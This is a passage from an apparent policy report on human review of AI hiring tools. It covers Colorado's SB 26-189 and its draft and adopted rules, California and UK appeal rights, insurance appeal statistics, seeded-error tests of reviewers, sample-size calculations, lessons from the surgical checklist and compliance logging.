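| Setting bail | Circumstances that the checklist omits | Poor for most judges, good for a few | A reason for every decision, and regular feedback to each judge |
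| Hiring for service jobs with a validated test | Impressions from meeting the applicant | Unfavourable | Reinstatement only, for a stated fact |
| Screening CVs | Knowledge of the job, and errors in the extracted data | No direct evidence on later job performance | Reinstatement for a stated fact, or with a second reviewer's agreement |

Somebody else can check a stated fact about the application, such as "the CV lists the forklift licence that the tool recorded as missing", but can't check a label like Kentucky's "flight risk". "Stronger cultural fit" has the same problem and could easily hide the kind of preference that Hoffman and colleagues suspected. Reviewers will learn which words get an override accepted, so an inspector should compare a sample of the reasons with the CVs.

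Under the clause proposed earlier, the reviewer judges each application before seeing the tool's output, so she doesn't know whether she is overriding the tool. The employer can still apply the rule afterwards. If she recorded "interview" and named a checkable fact, the applicant goes through. If she recorded only a favourable impression, a second reviewer reads the application.

### Language-model screeners

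All the override studies above used older tools. Kentucky's was a checklist, and Colorado's was a regression model that gave workers a number. A language model used for screening in 2025 or 2026 can read a whole application and write a persuasive paragraph supporting its rating. None of these studies can show how recruiters respond to such a paragraph, or whether they are right when they reject it.

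The newer hiring experiments described earlier don't compare override rules either. Every recruiter in the Philippine call-centre experiment had the same freedom to decide, and nobody in the Monash study saw the AI's scores before judging. Outside hiring, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, extended the Wisconsin bail research and found that replacing the judge with either the risk score or a language model would have led to worse decisions, though current language models are much stronger than the one they tested.

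A more capable screening model probably makes fewer errors, but it leaves the reviewer with less information that the model doesn't have. The Colorado agency gave its tool a narrow set of inputs, partly so that workers would stay responsible for judging the new allegation. An employer could copy this by letting the model check qualifications and experience while a recruiter alone reads the applicant's account of a career break or a request for a disability adjustment. The recruiter would then have a specific reason to disagree with the model.

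## Human review at the applicant's request

An applicant can sometimes give a reviewer a fact that justifies an override, such as a licence that the software missed. She usually gets the chance only after the employer has rejected her, and a review at that stage differs in three ways from one held before the decision.

Human review at the applicant's request reaches only the people who ask for it. Suppose software rejects 9,000 of 10,000 applicants, and one rejection in five is wrong, which makes 1,800 wrongful rejections. If 450 people ask for a review, and wrongly rejected applicants are four times as likely to ask as the other rejected applicants, they will make 225 of the requests. Even a reviewer who corrected all 225 errors would help only an eighth of the 1,800.

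A reviewer handling an appeal also nearly always knows that the application was rejected. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people judged the evidence less accurately when they saw a wrong verdict first. An employer can hide the score from the reviewer, but it can hide the rejection only by including the application, with any new facts added, in a batch of new applications.

A late review is useful because the applicant can supply new facts. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County and Colorado did well when they had information the tool lacked, and an applicant's request can put a recruiter in the same position. But the applicant has to know what the tool got wrong before she can correct it.

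### Colorado's law of May 2026

Colorado has gone further than California or the UK in specifying how such a review should work. Its 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), but the legislature repealed and replaced it first. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

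Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, if a tool materially influenced the decision to reject an applicant, the employer must within 30 days describe the decision and the tool's part in it, tell her how to get more information, and explain her rights. She can then ask the employer to correct wrong personal data. She can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide as far as is "commercially reasonable".

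The employer chooses the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also meet four conditions:

- She considers relevant, available primary evidence.
- She has training in how to conduct the review.
- She does not default to the system's output.
- She has enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output.

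The condition about primary evidence is probably the most valuable to an applicant. The Act doesn't define the term, but in hiring it should mean the CV and the answers themselves. The rule against defaulting to the output is harder to apply, because nobody can tell from one confirmed rejection whether the reviewer thought about it or just agreed.

The right to correct data does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant can make the employer add a licence missing from her record, but she can't demand a higher score, because that requires someone to make the decision again.

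### The draft rules on reviewers

The Act left the details to the state's Attorney General, whose department published draft rules in August. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required, "whenever feasible", a reviewer who was neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The more serious the decision, the better the reviewer had to understand the subject. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the employer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. These conditions cover much of what is missing from the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist, although a small firm could often argue that an independent reviewer wasn't feasible.

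The draft also banned automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. But the Act exempts some tools that only summarise information, so a recruiter might still be allowed to read a language model's summary of the appeal. If the summary omitted the licence, she would repeat the original mistake. A hiring rule should require her to read what the applicant sent.

The reviewer was then supposed to choose the kind of review that could change the result. If the tool seemed to have malfunctioned, she could have it corrected and rerun. If it had lacked important information, used the wrong factors or been applied to an unusual case, she would look at the applicant's new evidence. Rerunning the tool seems to conflict with the ban on automated help.

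One of the draft's examples shows how little a review might give an applicant. A shop refuses a customer its credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the cut-off, but doesn't examine the underlying evidence. If an employer handled a low fit score in the same way, the reviewer would check the software, but still nobody would have read the application. A regulator copying Colorado's rules for hiring should leave this example out.

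The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign of a meaningful review. That is a poor test because reviewers may examine a case carefully and find that the tool was right, or may reverse a decision carelessly to get rid of a complaint.

The draft listed seven factors for deciding whether a review was commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether it could be undone, the employer's size, the cost, and the supply of qualified reviewers. An employer that refused a review had to prove with specific evidence that the review was not commercially reasonable. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable after a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". Its examples were about housing, and one rejected job application would probably not qualify. Still, a large employer would struggle to show that spending twenty minutes of a recruiter's time on each person who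 asks is commercially unreasonable.

### What businesses and consumer groups wanted

The Department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. At the hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

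Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the October rule on human review was more prescriptive than the Act. He wrote that the Act requires "only" a trained person with authority to override the decision. His summary omits the Act's duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output, which are the parts most likely to make a review more than a formality. His objection is stronger where the rule adds to the Act, because the Act doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the original decision-maker.

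Crenshaw's objections about feasibility were more specific. If an employer did not hold the relevant data itself, the October draft gave it 15 days to list every third party that did. He wanted employers to have 45 days and to name only the company that had supplied the data directly. He also wanted the rules phased in, with the heaviest duties, such as human review, taking effect first. The Department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted, but he pointed out that such a statement would not bind anyone later.

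Crenshaw also complained about the missing cost estimate. Under state law, anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposal's publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. That left little time to read the rules and decide whether they needed one.

The sharpest disagreement affecting job applicants was over what they may see. The October draft entitled people to see their final score or rank. Crenshaw argued that this could expose a company's model and help fraudsters, and proposed disclosing only the categories of data behind the score. Fraud is a serious concern in lending, but less so in hiring, where a rejected applicant would learn one number about herself. Categories would also be nearly useless to her, because one such as "licences and qualifications" wouldn't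 reveal that the software had recorded her as having none.

On the other side, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay joined EPIC in calling the proposals "a positive step" but asking for stronger rules. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made the most practical suggestions in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. She argued that a right to review "needs more than an invitation to appeal", and asked for reasons specific to each decision and records of what the reviewer considered.

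The August draft already did part of this. It did not let an employer cite only its "internal standards or policies" as the reason for a rejection, and it required the reviewer's reply to address the applicant's own evidence. But it accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough reason. An applicant told she was rejected for her "qualifications" would still have to guess which one the software had missed.

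### Adopted rules and halted enforcement

The rules the Attorney General adopted on 19 November are not yet final. Staney reports that they keep the ban on AI assistance. The employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. It has 15 days to answer a request for more information.

Enforcement is on hold because xAI challenged the 2024 act in a lawsuit, which the US Justice Department joined. An order of 27 April from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the rules, including rules for any replacement law, to ask for a preliminary injunction. The state can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. xAI has until 17 December if the adoption on 19 November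 counts as final; otherwise, the 28 days have not started.

Bloomberg Government reports that alleged violations before the end of the pause are protected from penalties and investigation, so an employer that ignores an applicant's request in January 2027 might never be fined for it. Sources disagree about who benefits from the pause. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI, while Proskauer, Bloomberg Government and Staney describe a general halt.

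Even after the pause, an applicant will depend on the state to enforce the Act, because it gives her no new right to sue. She can still bring a claim under discrimination law. Until 2030, the Attorney General must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the Department's work in the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

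### California and the United Kingdom

In California, a business can choose between letting people opt out of an automated decision in advance and letting them appeal afterwards to a person with authority to overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a business offering the opt-out must announce it before using the tool and explain what process it would use instead for anyone who opts out.

One clear advantage of an opt-out is that no score or rejection exists when the reviewer opens the file. But the applicant has to choose without knowing whether the tool would help or hurt her, and she may suspect that opting out will count against her. Businesses have a reason to prefer appeals, since successful applicants won't use them.

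Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires four safeguards when software alone makes a significant decision. The employer must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The article itself doesn't set a deadline, specify what the reviewer has to read, or require a reviewer who wasn't involved in the original decision, so the employer could ask the manager who set the pass mark to confirm the result.

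| | When the right arises | What the applicant can get | Main gap in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | After a rejection that a tool materially influenced, even if a person decided | Correction of data, and human review | The employer may refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable |
| California | When a tool decides without human involvement | An opt-out beforehand or a human appeal afterwards | Exempts tools that only assess ability to do the job and do so without unlawful discrimination |
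| UK | When a decision involves no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | No right under this article if a person was meaningfully involved |

A hiring rule could use Colorado's trigger and, like the UK's rule, have no "commercially reasonable" exception. An applicant could then ask for another person to read her file without first having to establish whether a manager had really read it.

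### What health insurance appeals show

The Colorado and California rules have not taken effect, and there is no public record of how often rejected job applicants ask for a review or succeed. US health insurance has such records. The health policy organisation KFF published two analyses in January 2025, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*. The first covers prior authorisation, which is an insurer's advance approval of a treatment, in Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans mainly for people over 65. The second covers Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act (ACA), and its figures are for the federal website, HealthCare.gov.

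| 2023 | Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | Marketplace plans, in-network claims |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 3.2 million requests (6.4%) | 73 million claims (19%) |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.7% | Under 1% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 81.7% | 44% |
| Share of all denials reversed on appeal | About 9.6% | Under 0.5% |

The last row follows from the two above it. The figures are evidence about appeals rather than AI, because they cover all denials, whether software or a person made them.

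Appeals change outcomes for the people who make them. In Medicare Advantage, insurers reversed about 306,000 denials in one year. Nobody appealed another 2.8 million denials, so the right to appeal had no direct effect on them. Patients may appeal prior authorisation denials more often because they are still waiting for the treatment and their doctors can make the case for them. Job applicants have no equivalent of the doctor and less at stake in any one application, so their appeal rate may well be closer to the marketplace figure.

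The share of all the denials that were wrong may differ from the four in five reversed on appeal. The plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth treated the two rates as the same. They alleged that nH Predict, an algorithm for estimating how long patients would need care after leaving hospital, had an error rate of 90%, because insurers or judges had reversed about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed.

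But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If the unappealed Medicare Advantage denials were as weak as the appealed ones, appeals would have reversed another 2.3 million of them, or none if they were all sound. Appeal figures alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department had experts examine a random sample of 250 prior authorisation requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week of June 2019. About 13% met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. That is far below the 82% reversal rate on appeal, but if 13% of the 3.2 million denials in 2023 were wrong, that would be about 416,000. Insurers reversed 306,000 denials in total, so at least 110,000 wrong ones would have stood.

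This estimate is rough, since it applies a 2019 rate to 2023. A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have added a missing document or the insurer may have decided the dispute wasn't worth the expense. Some failed appeals were probably justified, since the insurer usually judges the first appeal itself.

To judge how well its tool works, an employer therefore needs a random sample of rejections, as described earlier. A low number of appeals is not evidence that the tool works, nor is a high success rate among appeals evidence that it is mostly wrong. Appeals are better for finding particular faults, because the applicant often knows exactly which fact is wrong.

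### One applicant, from rejection to reply

Suppose a woman in Denver applies to supervise a warehouse. Her CV lists a forklift certificate under the issuing company's name, and the software records that she has no licence. In the table, the employer takes all the time it is allowed, and she replies the day after each message. The 45-day deadline for sending her data comes from the August draft, and the other deadlines are in the adopted rules.

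| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The employer rejects her after seeing the tool's low score |
| 31 March | It sends a notice explaining the tool's role, the main reasons and her rights |
| 1 April | She asks for the personal data behind the decision |
| 16 May | The employer sends her score and the data, including "forklift licence: none" |
| 17 May | She sends a copy of the certificate and asks for a correction and a human review |
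| 27 May | The employer confirms that it has her request |
| 1 July | The reviewer finishes, and the employer sends the result |

The whole process takes four months. She could save 46 days by asking for a review on 1 April, but she would have to guess what had gone wrong. The August draft would have required the employer to suspend the rejection during the review "where possible", but a company that needs a warehouse supervisor in March is unlikely to leave the job open until July.

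The applicant's requests for a correction and a review could lead to two procedures. Under the August draft, the employer would correct the licence entry and repeat the decision process with the right data, which could mean running the software again. For the human review, someone other than the original manager would read her CV and certificate without the tool's help. The reply would have to give the reviewer's decision, the type of review, the factors considered, and the reasons. "You did not meet our criteria" would not be enough. The reviewer might write that the certificate is valid and the applicant should have an interview, or that it is valid but the job also needs two years of managing staff, which the CV doesn't show.

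A hiring rule could make this much faster by requiring the employer to include the extracted data in the rejection email. The software already holds the data, so including it would cost little, and the applicant could spot the missing licence on the first day. With ten days to request a review and ten more to complete it, she would have an answer by 21 March. If the employer had already filled the job, it could offer her an interview for the next similar vacancy.

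Her appeal could also help applicants who didn't appeal. If the software missed her certificate because of its name, it has probably missed the same certificate on other CVs. The August draft allowed the employer to correct the tool and rerun her case, but it didn't require a search for other affected applicants. A hiring routine should require one, because the employer can search its stored CVs for the certificate's name in minutes and reconsider everyone it finds.

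## Testing a routine before requiring it

Most of the hiring steps proposed so far, including hiding the score from the reviewer and answering an appeal within ten days, have not been tested in a real recruitment campaign. A regulator that requires untested steps may make thousands of employers waste time on them. It can first run a pilot with a few employers to find out whether the steps work.

### Steps, decisions and outcomes

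A pilot can measure whether reviewers followed the steps, whether they made better decisions, and whether better applicants were selected. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the next.

| Result | Measure in hiring |
|---|---|
| Steps followed | Share of applications that the reviewer read and judged before the score appeared, according to the logs and to somebody watching a sample of reviews |
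| Decisions improved | Share of the tool's wrong recommendations that reviewers corrected, and share of its right ones that they spoiled |
| Outcomes improved | Share of a random sample of rejected applicants who pass an interview, with a manager who doesn't know that the routine rejected them (lower is better) |

Speed and reviewers' confidence are easier to measure than accuracy but can mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An employer that only surveyed its recruiters about such a display could wrongly conclude that it made their reviews more accurate.

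### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewer A corrects 50 of the wrong ones and changes nothing else. Reviewer B changes 50 recommendations at random, so he corrects about 5 errors and introduces about 45.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 50% (50 of 100) | 5% (5 of 100) |
| Spoiling rate | 0% (0 of 900) | 5% (45 of 900) |
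| Errors left at the end | 50 | 140 |
| Accuracy, starting from 90% | 95% | 86% |

The *spoiling rate* is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In the symbols of the earlier cost rule, where *p* is the share of wrong recommendations, *c* the catch rate and *s* the spoiling rate,

override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

change in accuracy = *p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *s*

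The override rate counts good and bad changes together, while accuracy depends on the difference between them. A regulator that set a minimum override rate would therefore reward Reviewer B as much as Reviewer A.

A respectable catch rate can also mislead without the spoiling rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If recruiters disagreed at the same rates with the 1,000 recommendations above, and acted on every disagreement, they would correct 44 errors and create 90 new ones, lowering accuracy from 90% to about 85%. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if the tool is wrong more than about 19% of the time.

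The review might still be worthwhile for recommendations to reject. At the earlier costs of £200 for a lost applicant and £50 for a needless interview, the 44 corrections would save £8,800 and the 90 mistakes would cost £4,500.

The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of false positives but 40% of false negatives, which is a good reason to report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. They also seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's output, revising 21% when it was wrong and 17% when it was right. A hiring test should count the decision that would have reached the applicant, because a reviewer who privately doubts a wrong rejection but lets it stand has not corrected it.

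### Running a test with seeded errors

An employer can measure both rates with seeded errors, in four steps:

1. Two people who know the job, and haven't seen the tool's output, pick applications that clearly meet or clearly fail its stated requirements.
2. The tester gives some of these applications a wrong recommendation and leaves the others with the right one. Without the right ones, the test can't measure spoiling.
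3. The tester mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary queue.
4. The system records each reviewer's final decision and removes the test cases before it sends anything to applicants.

The tester should never attach a false recommendation to the application of somebody who is waiting for an answer. Invented applications are safer, as are applications from closed vacancies with names and other identifying details changed. Even these can harm real applicants if a reviewer has only 50 interview places and gives one to a test case, so the employer has to refill any place that a test case takes. The employer should also keep test cases out of its selection rates and any data used to retrain the tool.

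Airports have long run a similar test. X-ray machines insert pictures of prohibited items into images of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. The pictures vary in difficulty and don't always look realistic, so a screener's result depends partly on which ones she got. Hiring tests would have the same problem. Deleting a licence from the data the software extracted copies a fault that real tools have, but a reviewer could recognise a very low score on a superb CV as a test.

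Screeners also miss a larger share of dangerous items when those items are rare. If a quarter of the test recommendations are wrong, reviewers will probably be more alert than with a tool that errs once in a hundred cases, and the test will overstate their catch rate. Seeding errors in about 5% of the queue is a reasonable compromise. The test also covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, so it doesn't replace a second reading of randomly chosen rejections.

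### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 30% of wrong recommendations under the old routine, and a regulator wants to know whether a new one raises this to 50%. By the usual convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size (its *power*) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of seeded errors in each group is then

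*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.40 × 0.60) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50)]² ÷ (0.50 − 0.30)² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the 0.40 is the average of the two catch rates. Detecting smaller improvements requires much larger tests. For example, a rise from 30% to 40% requires about 356 seeded errors per group.

The formula assumes that every seeded error goes to a different reviewer. But each reviewer judges many, and a careful reviewer will do well on most of them, so 12 results from one person contain less information than one result from each of 12 people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of seeded errors per reviewer and *ρ* measures how similar one reviewer's results are, from 0 to 1. With 12 errors per reviewer and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier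 is 2.1, so each group needs about 196 seeded errors and 17 reviewers.

If seeded errors make up 5% of the queue, each reviewer reads 240 applications, which takes 20 hours at five minutes each. Most of that is work the reviewer would have done anyway. Few employers have 34 recruiters to spare, so a regulator or trade association would probably have to pool recruiters from several companies.

Measuring a change in the spoiling rate requires an even larger sample. If the tool is wrong one time in ten, raising the catch rate by 20 percentage points adds 2 points to accuracy, but raising the spoiling rate by 5 points removes 4.5. Detecting a rise in spoiling from 10% to 15% takes nearly 700 recommendations known to be right in each group, before adjusting for reviewers who judge more than one case, so a pilot large enough to detect a routine's benefit could easily miss a greater harm.

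An employer shouldn't rank individual recruiters on a short test, because a recruiter who catches 6 of 12 seeded errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 25% to 75%.

### Three designs

| Design | Who gets the new routine | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task | A random half of the participants, who judge test applications | Cheap, with known right answers | No real caseload, manager or vacancy |
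| Randomised trial among recruiters | Randomly chosen recruiters doing their ordinary work | Tests the routine under real pressure | Colleagues may copy each other |
| Staggered introduction | Every office, starting on dates set at random | Resembles the way a rule would arrive | Needs a lot of data over many months |

Laboratory tasks are best for discarding bad ideas. A regulator could use them to compare several ways of showing a score in a few weeks, and most of the evidence on order and explanations comes from such experiments. But they can't show whether a recruiter with 60 files left on a Friday afternoon will still make a judgment before looking at the score.

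In a randomised trial, some recruiters work under the new routine while others keep the old one. Assigning whole recruiters or teams is usually better than assigning single applications, because a recruiter who has just judged ten CVs without scores may judge the eleventh the same way even if it comes with a score. The Swedish mammography trial, by contrast, assigned individual women, and the Philippine interview experiment assigned individual applicants. This suited both studies because software could route each case to its assigned procedure.

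Researchers call a staggered introduction a *stepped-wedge trial*. Suppose an employer has five offices. All use the old routine for three months, and then one office switches every four weeks, in an order drawn by lot. The employer compares each office's results with its earlier results and with those of offices that haven't switched yet. If the provider updates the software in the fourth month, the employer can see what the update did by itself in the offices still using the old routine. The design suits an employer that can't train everyone at once, and every office ends up with the new routine.

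### Checklists or experiments

Regulators also have to decide how much testing to ask of each employer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight requirements. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer is trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an experiment, researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs and override them correctly while monitoring the system for a set time.

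A checklist requires few resources, but an organisation can pass it without effective oversight. An experiment can measure whether oversight is effective, but it requires people trained in psychology or user research, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Nobody knows how often to repeat an experiment after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible.

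They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. Their paper sets out a position and reports no data, and this trigger would miss cases where the checklist gives a clear but wrong answer.

For hiring, it seems better for public bodies to pay for experiments on a few routines, and for most employers to have to show only that they follow one that worked. Langer and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that requirements may need to draw on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Small employers would benefit most, since they could not recruit 34 reviewers for a test.

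### The surgical checklist

The best-known case of a simple routine becoming compulsory is the surgical checklist, which involves no AI. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced it in 2008 for surgical teams to go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, the team confirms the patient's identity, checks that she has had antibiotics and counts the sponges.

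Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

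Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local leader, support from management, training and information about its own weak points. There was no comparison group, and the staff knew about the study. The measured steps don't fully explain the results either. Across all sites, the share of patients for whom teams completed six key safety steps rose from 34% to 57%. But one hospital completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after, and its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. That drop may have been due to the new team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, or to the staff knowing they were being studied, or to chance.

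Without waiting for more evidence, Britain's National Health Service began a national checklist programme within weeks of publication, and Ontario made hospitals publicly report their use of a checklist from July 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes in the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals introduced checklists, covering more than 215,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

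That result rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, but the checklist may still have had a smaller effect. The plausible range for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the observed difference was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in the three months after hospitals introduced the checklist.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the disappointing result:

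- **Teams may not have used the checklist properly.** Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010, but they were reporting on themselves. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.
- **The province required no team training.** This can't be the whole explanation, because 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special or educational programme, though some of these may have been thin.
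- **The study may have been too small and too early.** Atul Gawande, who had helped to lead the eight-hospital study, argued that it included too few operations, that the cases weren't complex enough and that three months was too short, according to Health Quality Ontario. But Urbach and colleagues had enough operations to detect an effect as large as the earlier one, and got similar results with longer periods.
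- **The earlier results may have been too good.** People often work better when they know that someone is studying them, and hospitals that improve are more likely to publish.

Later evidence strongly supports the first explanation. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 45 gynaecological operations with video. Teams had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in blood-vessel operations. For the pause before the operation, teams reported completing 95.5% of the items but were observed completing 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to begin the pause. Neither study took place in Ontario in 2010,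 but together they make a self-reported 98% hard to believe.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports a stepped-wedge trial in Norway which suggests that the checklist can work when teams use it fully. The researchers introduced it to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order during 2009 and 2010. The complication rate was 19.9% before the checklist and 11.5% in operations where teams completed all three parts, a fall of 8.4 percentage points. That comparison makes the checklist look better by leaving out operations where teams skipped some or all of it. Including them reduces the fall to 7.5 points, which is still large. Deaths did not fall significantly overall. With only five groups, randomising the order gives limited protection against chance differences. Orthopaedic operations were also much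 more common after the introduction, although the fall in complications remained after adjustment for this.

Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues later analyzed 3,702 operations at one of the hospitals to see how the checklist affected care and outcomes. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* reports that the share of patients who got antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and that infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. Members of the implementation team had given advice in the operating rooms and put up posters showing how often teams used the checklist.

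South Carolina tried a voluntary programme with shared training. Between 2010 and 2013, deaths after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14 hospitals that took part and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% in the other 44 (Mathias, 2017). Hospitals that volunteer are probably keener to improve than those that don't, so the programme may explain only part of the difference.

### From a pilot to a mandate

Ontario required hospitals to report that they used the checklist, which is much easier to require than the coaching and leadership that came with it elsewhere. A hiring regulator could make the same mistake by running a pilot with enthusiastic employers and on-site advisers, then giving other employers only a written rule. To avoid this, it could compare three groups of recruiters in the pilot. One would keep the old routine, another would get the new one with coaching, and the third would get only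 the written rule and the standard training that a mandate would provide. If only the coached group improves, the regulator would have to require and fund coaching, or leave the routine voluntary.

Ontario's figures covered the steps teams reported and the final outcomes, but nothing reliable in between, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the checklist didn't work or teams hadn't really used it. A hiring pilot can distinguish the two by seeding errors and observing recruiters directly. If recruiters follow the steps and catch no more errors, the regulator should change the steps. If recruiters skip the steps, the regulator should first check how many files they have to read.

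The regulator should also decide in advance which result would stop the mandate, because an agency that has announced a rule will be tempted to find some measure on which it succeeded. If a tool is wrong one time in ten and both kinds of error are equally harmful, a 20-point rise in the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch justifies at most a 2.2-point rise in the share of its correct decisions that they spoil. If losing an applicant is four times as bad as holding a needless interview, the limit rises to 8.9 points for reviews of rejections.

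If every employer has to adopt a routine on the same date, there is no comparison group. Haugen and colleagues point out that randomised trials of the surgical checklist are no longer possible in countries such as the United Kingdom, where the checklist is already national policy. A hiring regulator could keep a comparison group for a while by drawing lots to decide which large employers start in January, April or July. In the EU, the oversight duties for hiring systems begin in December 2027, which leaves about a year to test a routine on employers who don't yet have to follow one.

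## Checking that organisations follow the routine

Once a regulator has made a routine compulsory, someone has to check whether employers follow it. Asking employers is not enough. Surgical teams' own records, for example, did not match the videos of their operations. Inspectors can't film every recruiter, but the software recruiters use to read applications can log much of what they do.

### What the logs can prove

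| Record | What it can establish | What it can't prove | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of opening | Whether the reviewer opened the file before rejecting the applicant | That she read it | A script opens every file in turn |
| Time spent | Whether she had enough time to read it | That she was at her desk | She leaves files open |
| Screen contents | Whether the score appeared before she recorded a judgement | That she hadn't seen the score elsewhere | She looks it up in a spreadsheet or another window |
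| Reason | Whether the fact she cites is in the CV | That this fact led to her decision | She pastes a stock phrase or has a language model write one |
| Result | Whether she departed from the recommendation | Whether she was right | An administrator changes the entry after a complaint |

Logs are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. If a reviewer never opened a file, she can't have read it unless she had a printed copy.

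Any one of these records is easy to fake, but keeping them all consistent is harder. Suppose a log shows 120 files open for four minutes each within a four-hour shift. That is eight hours of reading, so some files must have been open at the same time. A simple script also tends to open files at regular intervals, whereas a person takes longer over some CVs than others.

The employer usually controls the log and could rewrite it before an inspection. Engineers can make such changes detectable by giving each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so that changing one entry changes every later code. If the employer sends the regulator the last code of each day, an inspector can detect later changes to that day's entries. An entry could still have been false when it was first written, so the inspector also has to talk to reviewers and watch some of them work.

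A first check requires only a few files. If reviewers never opened 10% of the rejected applications, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If they never opened 2%, the chance is 45%. The inspector has to draw the sample, because an employer would offer the files with the best records.

### New York City's Local Law 144

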